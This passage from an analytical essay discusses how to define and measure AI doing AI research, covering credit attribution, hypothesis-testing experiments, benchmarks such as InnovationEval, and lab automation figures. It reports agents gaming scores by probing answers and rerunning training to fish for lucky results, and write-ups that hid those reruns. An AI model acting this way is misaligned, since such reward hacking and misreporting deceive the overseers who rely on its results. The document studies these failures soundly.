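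AI that redesigns a chip may be doing real research, but in chip design rather than AI research. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) includes chip designs and manufacturing processes even in its narrowest version of recursive self-improvement. This makes sense for a term about feedback, but helping to make better AI isn't enough to count as doing AI research, since a new power station helps too. Improvements that AI makes to chips or power supply count toward the progress speedup, and they affect the research speedup only where the extra compute lets researchers run more experiments.

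### Why shares of credit do not add up

If Mara and her agent both did research, we might ask how much each of them did. A contributor to the forum thread compared this to asking how much of your driving the tyres do and how much the transmission does, when the car needs both.

Suppose a team produces six useful results a month with an agent and two without it, while the agent produces none on its own. If we measure each contribution by how much output would be lost without it, the agent seems responsible for four of the six results (67%) and the people for all six (100%). The shares add up to 167% because four of the results needed both the people and the agent, and this method counts them twice.

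The best-known way to make the shares add up to 100% is the Shapley value from game theory. It is the average of what a contributor adds across every order in which the contributors could join. If the people join first, they add two results and the agent adds four. If the agent joins first, it adds nothing and the people add six. On average the people add four and the agent adds two, so the agent's share is a third.

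Giving equal credit to every contributor a project needs is a reasonable convention, but AI's share then depends on how one counts the contributors. If a project needs one person and one agent, each gets half the credit. If the lab then splits the agent's job between two agents, one that writes the code and one that runs it, and the project needs both, each of the three contributors gets a third. AI's share has risen from a half to two thirds, although AI does the same work as before.

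Shares add up when one contributor can fully replace another. If an agent labels 300 images and a person labels 700, the agent did 30% of the labelling. Most inputs to research are somewhere between fully replaceable and indispensable, and the elasticity of substitution describes where. In the formula economists commonly use, removing either input reduces output to zero if the elasticity is 1 or less, but not if it is higher. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated the elasticity between researchers' labour and research compute, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. The two inputs were substitutes in one statistical model, but in another, which took account of the size of the largest AI models, they were complements, meaning that each is of little use without the other. So even for these two broad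 inputs, it is unclear from the data whether both are indispensable.

Spending is no better a guide to credit. As the forum thread points out, if computers get cheaper at a job they already do, their share of the budget falls while their share of the tasks stays the same. Anthropic reports that AI completed 26% of its research work with only high-level supervision. That figure measures who did the work, not who deserves credit for the results, which may have depended entirely on people's decisions, on AI's labour, or on both.

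### Published definitions

Published definitions combine the five criteria in different ways. Takagi (2023), in *Speculative Exploration on the Concept of Artificial Agents Conducting Autonomous Research*, provisionally defines research as the attempt to produce new knowledge for a particular society by constructing a question, generating a hypothesis and verifying it. The definition specifies a society because a machine that copies human research methods might produce knowledge that is new only to itself. Takagi also explains why constructing questions is hard to automate. Hypothesis generation starts from a question and verification starts from a hypothesis, but it is unclear what question construction should start from. A system that constructs questions also has to judge which gaps in knowledge are worth filling. In Mara's case, she supplied the question and her agent generated and verified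 a hypothesis.

Andrew White, a co-founder of FutureHouse, which builds AI for science, defines an AI scientist by its input and output. According to FutureHouse's *What is an AI Scientist?*, the input is a general direction of discovery, and the output is experimental results, an analysis and a paper describing a novel discovery that could pass peer review in its field. A person can still choose the overall goal, such as figuring out how the brain works. This definition is fairly easy to apply because nobody has to look inside the system, but it suits company research less well. A lab may never write up its most valuable improvements, and Mara's fix could be worth a lot of money without being new enough for a journal.

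The State of AI Report, an annual survey of the field, counts an AI system as doing research if it "owns the loop", meaning that it drives the work from the hypothesis through the experiment and analysis to the paper. People may set the broad domain and provide physical access, but they may not supply the central idea. Its *Can AI Agents Make Scientific Discoveries?* applies this test to AlphaEvolve, which found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, the first improvement in that setting since 1969. The algorithm was new, so AlphaEvolve can meet the requirement about the central idea, but the result narrowly fails the test because people chose the problem, wrote the evaluator and decided that the result mattered.

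The State of AI Report also requires that independent scientists validate the result, which confuses who did the work with how good the work was. King separates the two with a scale of autonomy from 0 to 5. At Level 3, a system runs the whole research cycle within a question and a range of experiments that people fixed in advance, which describes Mara's agent well. At Level 4, it forms its own subsidiary questions, and at Level 5, it can identify important problems for itself. King notes that a Level 3 system may make an important discovery while a Level 5 system produces trivial or incorrect work.

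Level numbers mean little without the scale they come from. The AI Scientist, a 2024 system from the company Sakana AI, goes from an idea for a machine-learning experiment to a finished paper. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) puts it at Level 4, on a scale that separates initiative and execution from scientific judgment. *AutoResearch AI* (2026) gives it as an example of Level 2, because people still have to verify its results and take responsibility for them. King doesn't class it as an AI scientist, despite its name.

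*The Last AI Built by Humans*, which 35 Chinese researchers published in September 2026, covers a narrower subject, AI that improves itself. The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026) describes the paper's five levels. At Level 1, AI carries out upgrades that people designed. At Level 2, it finds its own weak spots and decides how to fix them. At Level 3, it also controls what it learns next, at Level 4 how it adapts after release, and at Level 5 the improvement process itself. The researchers sorted 491 papers into these levels and put 75.4% at Levels 1 and 2, and 5.9% (about 29 papers) at Level 5.

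The levels record what AI controls, and a system can control its own improvement process without improving much, so those 29 papers don't show that runaway self-improvement has arrived. AIDE², the agent that rewrote its own software and used each new version for the next round, arguably reaches Level 5, although its underlying model never changed. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) recommends recording the quality of each successor separately from such changes. Level 5 also doesn't meet the no-person criterion because, according to The Rundown AI, people can still set the objectives, protect the evaluations, control access to resources and veto releases.

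### Forecasting, credit and regulation

Someone who wants to predict when better models will arrive should use the speed criterion, despite the compiler objection, because the date doesn't depend on who deserves credit for the ideas. Compilers sped up research too, but the past trend already includes their effect, so a forecaster has to add only new speedups. Speed is hard to observe directly, though. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) criticizes forecasters for extrapolating whatever is easy to measure instead of how close AI is to doing AI research, and proposes a new way to track how much of that research is automated. O\*NET is a US database that breaks occupations down into tasks. A record of tasks can't replace a measure of speed, because the tasks AI has taken over may not include the bottleneck, but it could give early warning that few tasks are left for people.

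The idea criterion is the best starting point for assigning credit, because credit concerns a particular result. The speed criterion is far too broad, since whoever paid for the chips sped up every project in the lab but did not discover what Mara's agent discovered. Some philosophers would still deny the agent credit, because they think a discoverer needs capacities such as general understanding and awareness of its own reasoning. Duede and Friedman disagree and argue that discovery depends on successfully negotiating a gap in knowledge, which an AI system can do. Their account also explains why a list of 3,000 hypotheses earns so little credit. People still don't know which one to believe, so the gap remains. Percentages can't divide credit sensibly when every contributor is indispensable, so it is better to record who supplied the question, the hypothesis and the test, which takes one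 sentence for Mara's project.

The cycle criterion suits regulation best, because regulators care whether people can still notice a bad change and stop it. A threshold set at the point where no person is needed may come too late for regulators to intervene, and a company could stay under it by paying one employee to approve everything. The task criterion is too broad, since it would cover every firm with a coding assistant. To apply the cycle criterion, a regulator can check a lab's logs to see who proposed each change, who tested it and who decided what to do next.

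The Huxiu (虎嗅网) essay *递归自我改进(RSI)成为AI界新焦点，风险与监管方案引发讨论* (2026) proposes rules that get stricter as AI does more of the research. Ordinary research assistance would face no extra limits. AI that optimises towards a fixed goal would have to run in isolation and keep logs, and AI that proposes its own hypotheses would face limits on resources and compulsory outside tests. Once AI did most of the research process, a lab would need a special licence and continuous audits. The rules would in principle ban unsupervised development of full self-improvement. The essay also proposes dividing the steps among different systems, so that no single system could propose, test and approve the same change.

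Rules based on the cycle criterion would still miss the danger that a lab's research could move too fast for people to understand what they are approving, even if they approve every step. A regulator would therefore need to track the speed of research as well.

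## Testing whether AI can originate, test and revise a hypothesis

Of the five criteria for doing research, the cycle of proposing, testing and revising a hypothesis is the easiest to build an experiment around. The early model for such an experiment is Adam, the yeast-gene robot that Ross King and colleagues described in *The Automation of Science* (2009). Biologists knew that certain chemical reactions in yeast each need an enzyme, but they didn't know which genes produced some of those enzymes. Adam looked up genes that produce the same enzyme in other organisms, searched yeast for similar genes, and proposed that one of them produced the enzyme. It then grew yeast lacking that gene alongside ordinary yeast, with and without chemicals connected to the reaction, and compared the two. If the gene had nothing to do with the reaction, the chemicals should have affected both kinds of yeast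 in the same way.

Adam tested 20 such hypotheses about 13 enzymes. Its experiments supported 12 for which there had been no earlier evidence, and King's team checked some of its conclusions by hand. In the literature, the team found that other biologists had already published good evidence for six of the 20, which Adam had treated as unsolved because its database was incomplete. These six were a useful check on the method because Adam had reached the published answers without access to them, but they were not AI-originated hypotheses because people had reached the same answers first.

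King's team knew exactly what was in the database Adam used, so they could rule out that Adam had drawn on those papers. Language models are trained on a large part of the internet, so often nobody can tell whether a model worked out an idea or reproduced it from its training data.

### What a sound test needs

A test needs a record of who proposed what. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), an agent experimented with the design of AI models. For every hypothesis, it filled in a fixed form with why the idea seemed worth trying, the earlier work it drew on, the exact change, the compute limit and the result. It tested only one change at a time, so each result applied to one hypothesis. Because the agent fills in the form itself, a record of everything people typed to it is better evidence. For Mara's project, that record would show that she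 brought up the order of the text and the agent brought up the learning rate.

The idea must also be missing from the prompt and the training data. Testers can use a question whose answer nobody has published, or a model that finished training before the answer came out. But the newest models' training data usually includes the newest papers, so a test built on published work often has to use an outdated model.

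Next, there has to be a result that could prove the idea wrong. It should come from an experiment that the AI system can't tamper with or repeat until it gets lucky.

When the result is bad, the system has to decide for itself what to change. Even a little help can supply judgement the system lacks. If Mara had looked at the half-recovered score and asked her agent how the end of training differs from the beginning, she would nearly have given it the answer. Someone who runs a system ten times and continues only the most promising attempt is also supplying judgement, even if they give the system no hints.

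Finally, people should try the same problem with the same information, time and compute. Otherwise, the AI could score highly either because it is capable or because the problem is easy. Experiments fall short on this requirement more than any other, because skilled researchers are expensive and few can spare weeks to provide a baseline.

### How an answer can leak in

Google's AI co-scientist is a group of agents, built on the Gemini 2.0 model, that propose hypotheses, debate them and rank them in tournaments. *Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of the system on cf-PICIs, pieces of DNA that travel between bacteria inside virus-like shells. The question was how the same cf-PICIs get into many species of bacteria. José Penadés of Imperial College London and his colleagues, who had been studying cf-PICIs for about ten years, had found the answer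 but not yet published it. The shells can attach to tails from many viruses, and the tail determines which bacteria they can enter. The co-scientist proposed the same explanation within two days of being given the question.

*New Scientist* then reported that the material given to the co-scientist included a 2023 paper by the team, which described how cf-PICIs take tails from viruses. At the time, the researchers thought that a cf-PICI could use only the tails of viruses infecting the same cell. The co-scientist therefore only had to drop that restriction, because the paper already contained the idea of taking tails. Penadés told the magazine that all the pieces had already been published separately and that the system had put them together.

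This was still a real step that had taken the experts some time, but it was much smaller than the comparison of two days with ten years suggests. The ten years also included the laboratory work that showed the idea was right, which the co-scientist did not do. The researchers also gave the co-scientist a hint by asking about the one feature of cf-PICIs that they already knew had an interesting explanation. A cleaner test would be to run the system again without the 2023 paper and see whether the same hypothesis still ranked first.

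Penadés also told the BBC that the system had offered four other hypotheses, including one that his group had never thought of and was now working on. That one is a better candidate for an AI-originated hypothesis, because the group had no answer that could have leaked to the system. It still has to be tested by experiment.

### Judging ideas that nobody has tried

The easiest way to compare AI with people is to have both write ideas and ask experts to rate them. Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto of Stanford did this in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), with more than 100 language technology researchers. Reviewers who did not know where each idea came from rated the AI's ideas more novel than the experts', and perhaps slightly less feasible.

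For *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), the Stanford group randomly assigned the ideas to 43 researchers, who each spent over 100 hours on the experiments and wrote a short paper. Once reviewers could see the results, they lowered their scores for the AI's ideas much more than for the human ones, and the AI's lead disappeared. Ratings of untested ideas are therefore a poor guide to their quality and are biased in AI's favour.

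In *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?*, Si, Chu and colleagues (2026) measured how close AI's ideas come to the ones researchers chose. They took 152 papers that ICLR, a leading AI conference, had selected for talks in 2026. For each paper, they gave an agent the earlier papers it drew on and a general research direction, and asked the agent for ideas. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model too old to have been trained on these papers. Another model compared each idea with a checklist drawn from the real paper and scored it from 0 to 1.

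The agent's ideas scored 0.15 on average, or 0.29 counting only the best one for each paper. Those best ideas fully matched 42% of the checklist items about the problem the researchers had worked on, but only 12% of those about their method.

A low score doesn't make an idea bad, because two good researchers with the same reading list would also come up with different methods. Without knowing how much their methods would differ, it is hard to say whether 0.29 is low. How the agent arrived at its ideas is more informative. Si and colleagues read 20 of them and found that 17 mainly combined elements of the papers it had received, while none of the corresponding human ideas did. They then had GPT-6 Astra check all of the agent's ideas, and it put 78.4% in this category. The task may have encouraged this, since those papers were the agent's main material.

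Anthropic's next-step test also judged ideas that nobody tried. The best Claude model's suggestion beat the researcher's choice 64% of the time. The test used 129 moments from open-ended investigations, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. Anthropic picked them because the researcher had taken a detour, which makes the comparison much easier for the model to win than it sounds. Suppose a researcher tosses a coin to choose between two equally promising options. If we look only at the cases where the choice turned out badly, a model that also tosses a coin will pick the other option and seem wiser half the time, and tie the rest of the time.

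The judge, another copy of Claude, could see the result of the researcher's step. Nobody had tried the model's step, so there was no result that could count against it. A fair comparison would also include moments when the researchers chose well.

### Problems with a fixed score

Agents have done best on problems where a computer can score every attempt. In the study that Anthropic published in April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave agents a problem called weak-to-strong supervision: how can a weak model teach a strong one without holding it back? It stands in for the problem of how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The score was

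(strong model taught by the weak one − weak model) / (strong model taught with correct answers − weak model),

where each term is a model's performance on test questions. A score of 0 means that the strong model ended up no better than its teacher, and 1 means that the teacher's mistakes did no harm. If the weak model got 60% of the questions right and correct answers would have brought the strong one to 80%, a score of 0.23 would correspond to about 65% and a score of 0.97 to about 79%.

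Two of the researchers spent seven days on the problem and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which shared their findings on a forum, reached 0.97 in five days. Their combined 800 hours of work cost about $18,000. One of their simpler methods scored 0.75 by keeping only the half of the training examples where the weak teacher's answers best fitted the strong model's own measure of which examples are alike.

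The agents proposed ideas, tested them, and dropped or repaired the ones that failed. In early trials, they did worse when the researchers made them follow a fixed sequence of steps. When they could choose their own steps, they tended to check an assumption with a small experiment before using more compute to test the full idea, much as an experienced researcher would.

The comparison with people is weaker than it looks from the two scores. The researchers spent their week tuning four methods from earlier papers, not trying to invent a new one, and the agents probably put in several times as many hours. People also gave each agent a different, vague starting point, such as trying to reweight the training data. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that agents without these starting points soon settled on similar ideas and reached a bit less than three times the researchers'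 score, compared with four times for agents that had them.

The agents could have their answers scored as often as they liked, and they exploited this in ways none of the researchers had predicted. For example, an agent could change its answer to one question and see whether the score went up, which revealed the correct answer. Agents also trained the same method many times with different random settings and kept the luckiest result. Anthropic disqualified the cheating it detected, but a high score is still weak evidence that a method works in general when the agents had their answers to the same questions scored so many times.

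A better check is to try the methods on other tasks and models. The agents developed them on a task about choosing the better of two chat responses. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, still twice the human baseline. The second-best worked on mathematics but made performance on code worse. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, the model's score rose by half a point, which could easily be chance. They tried only one method, in a simple form, so this doesn't show that the agents' ideas are useless at full scale. But it fits the researchers' impression that the agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they are working with.

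*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a follow-up by Chen, Wen and Kirchner in August 2026, fixed several of these weaknesses. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had to train small models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and telling users what they want to hear. Before each training run, the agent described its method in a short paper, which it could not change after seeing the result. A separate program scored the trained model on several tests, plus one that the agents never learned about. For all ten behaviours, the agents' leading method also improved the model's score on this hidden test. The methods the researchers selected for further testing kept their gains on models up to 4.7 times larger.

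For a human baseline, 28 safety researchers contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the ten problems, and had up to eight hours to develop their methods. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. However, the researchers could only propose methods, without seeing a result and trying again, while the agents could test and revise theirs and tried roughly 150 per problem. This is therefore not a direct comparison, and Chen and colleagues do not treat it as one.

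The researchers also tested whether the agents need people for the initial idea. In 30 runs, the agents started from a researcher's idea, and in another 30 they chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. The agents could do without a researcher's idea partly because they could all read a survey of published methods, and they stayed close to it. On the problem of AI telling users what they want to hear, 98% of the agents' methods followed the approach of a single 2023 paper.

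### Rediscovering a method that people had found

Agents did much worse when compared with a recent human invention. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, an Epoch AI test in which an agent must invent a better way to train a language model that has already learned from text. The test compares the agent's method with SDPO, a method from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026). Ordinary reinforcement learning often gives a model only a grade for each attempt. With SDPO, the model also gets feedback, such as an error message. It recalculates how likely each word of its failed attempt would have been given that feedback, and training moves the predictions it makes without the feedback toward the new ones.

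Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 a strong existing method to improve on and 3,000 GPU-hours each (a GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour). Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement. Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, apparently by copying older methods Sol had access to, but it made training much slower. When Epoch AI compared scores after similar amounts of training time and left out gains from breaking the rules, Sol's share fell to 15%.

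By the time Epoch AI finished its write-up, newer models had come out that were probably trained on the SDPO paper. They could no longer be used to test originality, but they could show whether a model can rebuild a method it has already seen. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO, and it searched the code it had received for the method's name. Fable 5.1 started to build SDPO but gave up after several bad results. Neither matched the original paper's score, and neither did Fable 5 when Epoch AI gave it the paper.

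Sol's 15% therefore reflects more than originality, since a model can score badly because it never has the right idea or because it can't get the idea to work. Fable 5.1 had the right idea but abandoned it, which is a failure of testing and revising.

InnovationEval has so far compared the models with only one human method, SDPO, a success that its inventors chose to publish. Many teams try to improve training and find nothing worth publishing. A fair human baseline would be a team with the same 3,000 GPU-hours and no knowledge of SDPO, and that team might well find nothing too. The results show that the models can't yet reliably match a good published paper, but not that they are worse than a typical researcher. In an earlier test, *ResearchGym* (2026), an agent built on the older GPT-5 also rarely succeeded, beating the methods it had to improve on in one of 15 attempts.

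### Questions without a score

Many research questions have no score. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on two such questions, each the central question of a paper submitted to the NeurIPS conference but not yet public. The answers weren't on the web, so the agent couldn't look them up. The agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days to answer each question, with $3,000 to spend on running the model, plus money for chips. The researchers who had written the original papers supplied the questions, then reviewed the agent's papers as they would any conference submission. They had spent months on the same questions, so they could tell good work from work that was only plausible.

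One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when tables of data have changed so much that a model's predictions may no longer be reliable. The authors scored the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents handled the engineering and proposed reasonable hypotheses, but they were poor at testing and revising them. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired crashed machines without help, and the researchers found the agents' first ideas similar to their own early ones. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent, which was working on a detector, rejected six approaches in the first 14 hours, mostly because of small experiments with artificial data. Instead of starting again with the 110 hours it had left,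 it wrote a paper arguing that no such detector was possible. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called the conclusion "a huge leap", because the failure of a few methods is little evidence that the rest would fail.

A reviewing agent read the agents' drafts in round after round and never recommended acceptance. It identified many of the flaws that the human reviewers later pointed out, but the agents responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims. David Africa, who reviewed the personas paper, noticed that each time the agent dropped a hypothesis, it moved on to a narrower and duller one. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

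Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had faked results to make their papers look better. If anything, the agents gave up on their best ideas too readily. They would have scored well on a test that only checked whether a system drops an idea after a bad result, but a good researcher also asks whether the experiment was strong enough to trust.

Two papers is a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. The agents had to produce a paper and could not just report failure, which may have pushed one of them towards its sweeping negative conclusion. Some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. They disclosed this and released the reviews and many of the logs so that others could check their interpretation.

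They also repeated one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software. Sol found a better dataset but spent nearly all its budget in two days and made most of the same mistakes. They did not test Fable 5 because Anthropic had limited its abilities in frontier AI research. That restriction may also have lowered the model's score in InnovationEval.

Newer models have not obviously solved the problem. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six recent models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on their first attempts.

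### Getting past peer reviewers

Anonymous peer review prevents graders from being influenced by knowing that an AI system wrote a paper. The best-known attempt used The AI Scientist, a system that goes from an idea to a finished machine-learning paper. Its team submitted three of its papers to a workshop at the 2025 ICLR conference. Reviewers knew that some submissions came from AI but not which ones. One paper received an average score of 6.33, above the acceptance threshold and in the top 45% of submissions. The other two fell below the threshold. The team withdrew all three, as it had agreed with the organisers in advance. *Nature* published the research in March 2026, and Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* (2026) summarises it.

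The successful paper tested whether an extra penalty during training would make a network better at combining things it had already learned, and found that it did not. The system had therefore proposed an idea, tested it and concluded that it was wrong, which is more than many tests of AI ideas require.

The AI Scientist can run from start to finish alone, but for these papers people helped with its judgement by selecting the most promising work at each major stage. One success in three papers is also weak evidence of how often the system succeeds. If each paper had only a one-in-five chance of passing, at least one of three would still pass about half the time, since 1 − 0.8³ ≈ 0.49. Any success rate estimated from these papers would also apply only to work that people had selected.

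Acceptance also depends partly on luck. Kirgis and colleagues note that in 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two separate committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about one paper in four, and a rerun would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Workshops also have a lower standard for acceptance than the main conference, and none of The AI Scientist's papers came close to meeting the conference's standard.

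Stanford researchers organised the Agents4Science conference in October 2025 and tried to show how much humans contributed to each paper. AI systems had to be the main authors, and each paper came with a form that divided the work into developing the hypothesis, designing the experiments, analysing the data and writing. For each stage, the human co-authors chose one of four levels, from almost entirely human to almost entirely AI. This is much more informative than a single statement that AI wrote the paper, because AI can do most of the writing while contributing little to the hypothesis.

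The forms were self-reports, though, and people who enter a conference for AI authors have a reason to overstate the AI's contribution. The forms also don't capture well the work of choosing among ideas. If a system suggested 300 hypotheses and a person picked one, the co-authors could honestly report that the hypothesis came almost entirely from AI.

### Why the results diverge

An agent needs a fixed score to tell reliably whether its last change helped. In both of Anthropic's studies, each attempt took two hours or less, so an agent with poor judgement could compensate by making many attempts. The agents that worked on the NeurIPS questions got feedback only from reviewers, who kept rejecting their drafts, and the agents didn't know which criticisms mattered most.

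InnovationEval had a score too, so a score is not enough by itself. The room for improvement probably explains part of the difference. In Anthropic's April study, most existing methods scored around 0.2 out of 1, and in the August study, the researchers deliberately picked models with a lot of bad behaviour left to fix, whereas Epoch AI's agents started from a method that was already strong.

Selection can make AI look better or worse. The AI Scientist looks better because people picked its best work, and the next-step test makes Claude look better because Anthropic picked researchers' worst moments. InnovationEval makes AI look worse because it compares it with one of people's successes.

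A computer that picks the highest score has a similar effect. Suppose 150 methods are all equally good, and chance typically moves each score up or down by 2 points. The best of the 150 will score about 5 points above the average by chance. This makes retraining the same model over and over a tempting way to cheat. It accounted for 26 of the 39 cases of cheating that Chen and colleagues found among 1,601 methods. The remedy is to score the winner again on a test that wasn't used to choose it.

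Results also depend on whether anyone checks what the AI system reports. In InnovationEval, both models that had not seen the SDPO paper retrained nearly identical models to get lucky scores. Fable 5 described this in its working notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model), but its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them. The methods did very little, but both write-ups explained at length how they worked and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. A reader with only the write-ups would have concluded that both models had succeeded. Owen and Bye point out that an agent saves people much less work if they have to check everything it claims.

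How much these failures matter for AI progress depends on how much of AI research resembles a problem with a fixed score. Anthropic argues that most of it does, because big new ideas arrive years apart, and in between researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much frontier AI development depends on open-ended questions like the ones they used. Researchers can sometimes turn an open question into a scored one. Wen and colleagues expect this step to become the main bottleneck in safety research, with people spending less time proposing and testing ideas and more time designing scores that agents can't cheat. In their own study, agents found ways around the score that people had written.

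## Measuring AI's share of the work inside a laboratory

Tests show what agents can do on problems chosen for them, but not how much of a laboratory's everyday work AI does. Different measures of that share can give very different results, even for a single company. At Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 80% of the merged code in May 2026. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, interactive agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked, or about 86% of the combined hours. That same month, AI completed 26% of the company's AI research with only high-level supervision.

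Each of these figures measures a different quantity against a different total, so they don't contradict one another. Calculating a single percentage for AI's share requires deciding what the work consists of and how much each part counts.

### Epoch AI's task list

Epoch AI drew up its list of AI research tasks in June 2026 because O\*NET, the US database of occupations, was too vague for the purpose. O\*NET lists 15 tasks for computer and information research scientists. One is analysing problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software, which could describe almost anything an AI engineer does.

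Epoch AI's list has over sixty tasks in six phases: deciding what to work on, designing experiments and systems, building code and datasets, running them, analysing the results and communicating them. Each phase has smaller groups of tasks. The running phase, for example, has one group for watching training runs and rescuing those that go wrong, and another for keeping large clusters of chips working.

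The list's makers then rated how far they thought current AI automates each task, on this scale:

| Rating | What AI does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | Helps occasionally, for example by looking something up or polishing a write-up |
| 2 | Speeds up parts of the task, while a person does most of it and reviews everything |
| 3 | Does large parts under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and joins the parts together |
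| 4 | Does most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves |
| 5 | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

Epoch AI describes the ratings as quite subjective. Two people who watch the same researcher work with the same agent could easily disagree about whether she is directing it closely (3) or supervising it (4). An average of the ratings would be hard to interpret, because the steps between ratings aren't equal. Going from 1 to 2 might save someone an hour a week, while going from 4 to 5 might mean nobody checks the work any more.

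Counting the tasks rated 4 or 5 is a misleading way to measure AI's share of research, because Epoch AI didn't try to make the tasks equal in size. One task may take a few minutes a month and another half of everybody's week. Epoch AI split a task whenever it thought AI might automate the parts at very different times, and it divided tasks that need research taste especially finely, because people disagree about those. This makes the list good for finding out what is left for people to do.

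### What OpenAI's agents write

OpenAI used the list to sort the output of its researchers' coding agents between January and August 2026. It measured the output in tokens, the fragments of words that language models read and write. In January, most of the output was code for research and infrastructure. Every kind of work then grew, notably technical help and the monitoring of runs. High-level planning still made up a minimal fraction of the output in August.

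This fits OpenAI's statement that its staff set the research priorities, but the token counts are weak evidence for it. A decision to drop a project fits in one sentence, as did Mara's suspicion about the order of the text, while the code for a project can run to thousands of lines. Even if agents made every planning decision at OpenAI, planning would probably still be a small part of what they wrote.

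Counting decisions avoids this problem. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) counted them in about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it. The sessions came from Claude Code users in general, so the result doesn't describe AI laboratories in particular.

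The same analysis found that Claude did more work per instruction when the person knew more about the subject, so a large AI share can be partly due to skilled people. If a lab's best researchers left, its agents might do less of the work successfully, even with the same models.

### How the weights change the answer

Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week. She spends 20 of them coding and the other 20 choosing experiments, interpreting results and talking to colleagues. Then she gets an agent. She can now produce the same code in 2 hours, which she spends giving instructions and checking, and her other work still takes 20 hours. To keep things simple, give AI credit for all of the coding and none of the rest. AI's share of her work is then whatever share of the work coding represents:

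| How to weight the work | AI's share |
|---|---|
| Hours each part took before the agent | 20 of 40, or 50% |
| Hours each part takes her now | 2 of 22, or 9% |
| One point per task, with coding as one of five tasks | 1 of 5, or 20% |
| The same list, with coding split into writing, testing and debugging | 3 of 7, or 43% |

Her week is the same in each row. The 9% also holds whether she goes home early or fills the 18 hours she has saved with more research of the same kind, because coding takes one hour in eleven either way.

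Weighting tasks by her old hours is the better way to measure how much of her former job AI has taken over. Weighting them by her new hours shows where her time goes now, which helps in working out what would save her more of it, but it measures automation poorly because the better the agent gets, the less its work counts. If coding took her no time, AI's share by new hours would be zero, even though AI would be writing all the code. OpenAI similarly notes of its own figures that as automation advances, the tasks that are hardest to automate take up more of researchers' effort. In the example, those tasks go from 50% of her week to 91%.

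Old weights become outdated, though, just as a fixed basket of goods used to measure inflation eventually contains things that few people buy. A lab's best option is probably to publish AI's share with both sets of weights and say which year the old ones come from.

### What the 26% figure measures

The 26% figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a statement from September 2026. The company presents it as a measure of how far AI, rather than people, is building the next version of AI. Work counts only if AI leads it and people supervise only at a high level. Such work would rate roughly a 4 or 5 on Epoch AI's scale.

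A cut-off like this leaves out a lot of what AI does. If an agent wrote most of the code for an experiment while a researcher directed it closely, the work would be rated 3 and would not count toward the share. AI's contribution to the other 74% could therefore be large.

The cut-off can also make steady progress look sudden. The share rose from 1% to 26% in five months. In a lab with 100 equally important tasks, AI might lead one and do large parts of 25 others under close direction. If the models get somewhat better and people start to supervise those 25 less closely, AI's share jumps from 1% to 26%, but the average rating on Epoch AI's scale rises by only a quarter of a point. People would probably notice the change in their work, but it would not feel like a 26-fold increase.

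The choice of weights matters just as much. The researcher in the example could report anything from 9% to 50% for the same week, and 26% is well inside that range. If another lab announced that AI led 40% of its research, readers could conclude that it had automated more than Anthropic only if both labs had divided and weighted the work in the same way.

Anthropic produced the figure about itself, so the reliability of the judgements behind it matters. A constant error rate can't explain the rise. If the judging had wrongly credited AI with leading one in ten of the tasks it didn't lead, the earlier figure would have been at least 10%, not 1%. But the error rate could have risen, for instance if newer models describe their work more convincingly.

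The AI-led share also depends on how people choose to work. If a lab required staff to approve every step, its share would fall even if its models stayed the same. Anthropic expects its own numbers to shift if AI companies coordinate to slow down.

### Code, agent hours and interventions

A share of code is easier to calculate than a share of research, because software records who wrote each change. Anthropic says that Claude's share of merged code, which is code that became part of the company's permanent codebase, was in the low single digits before Claude Code came out in February 2025. The rise to more than 80% therefore took little over a year. Researchers also write many scripts that they run once and throw away. According to the AI news site The Decoder, Claude's share rises to an estimated 90% or more when scripts and experimental code are included.
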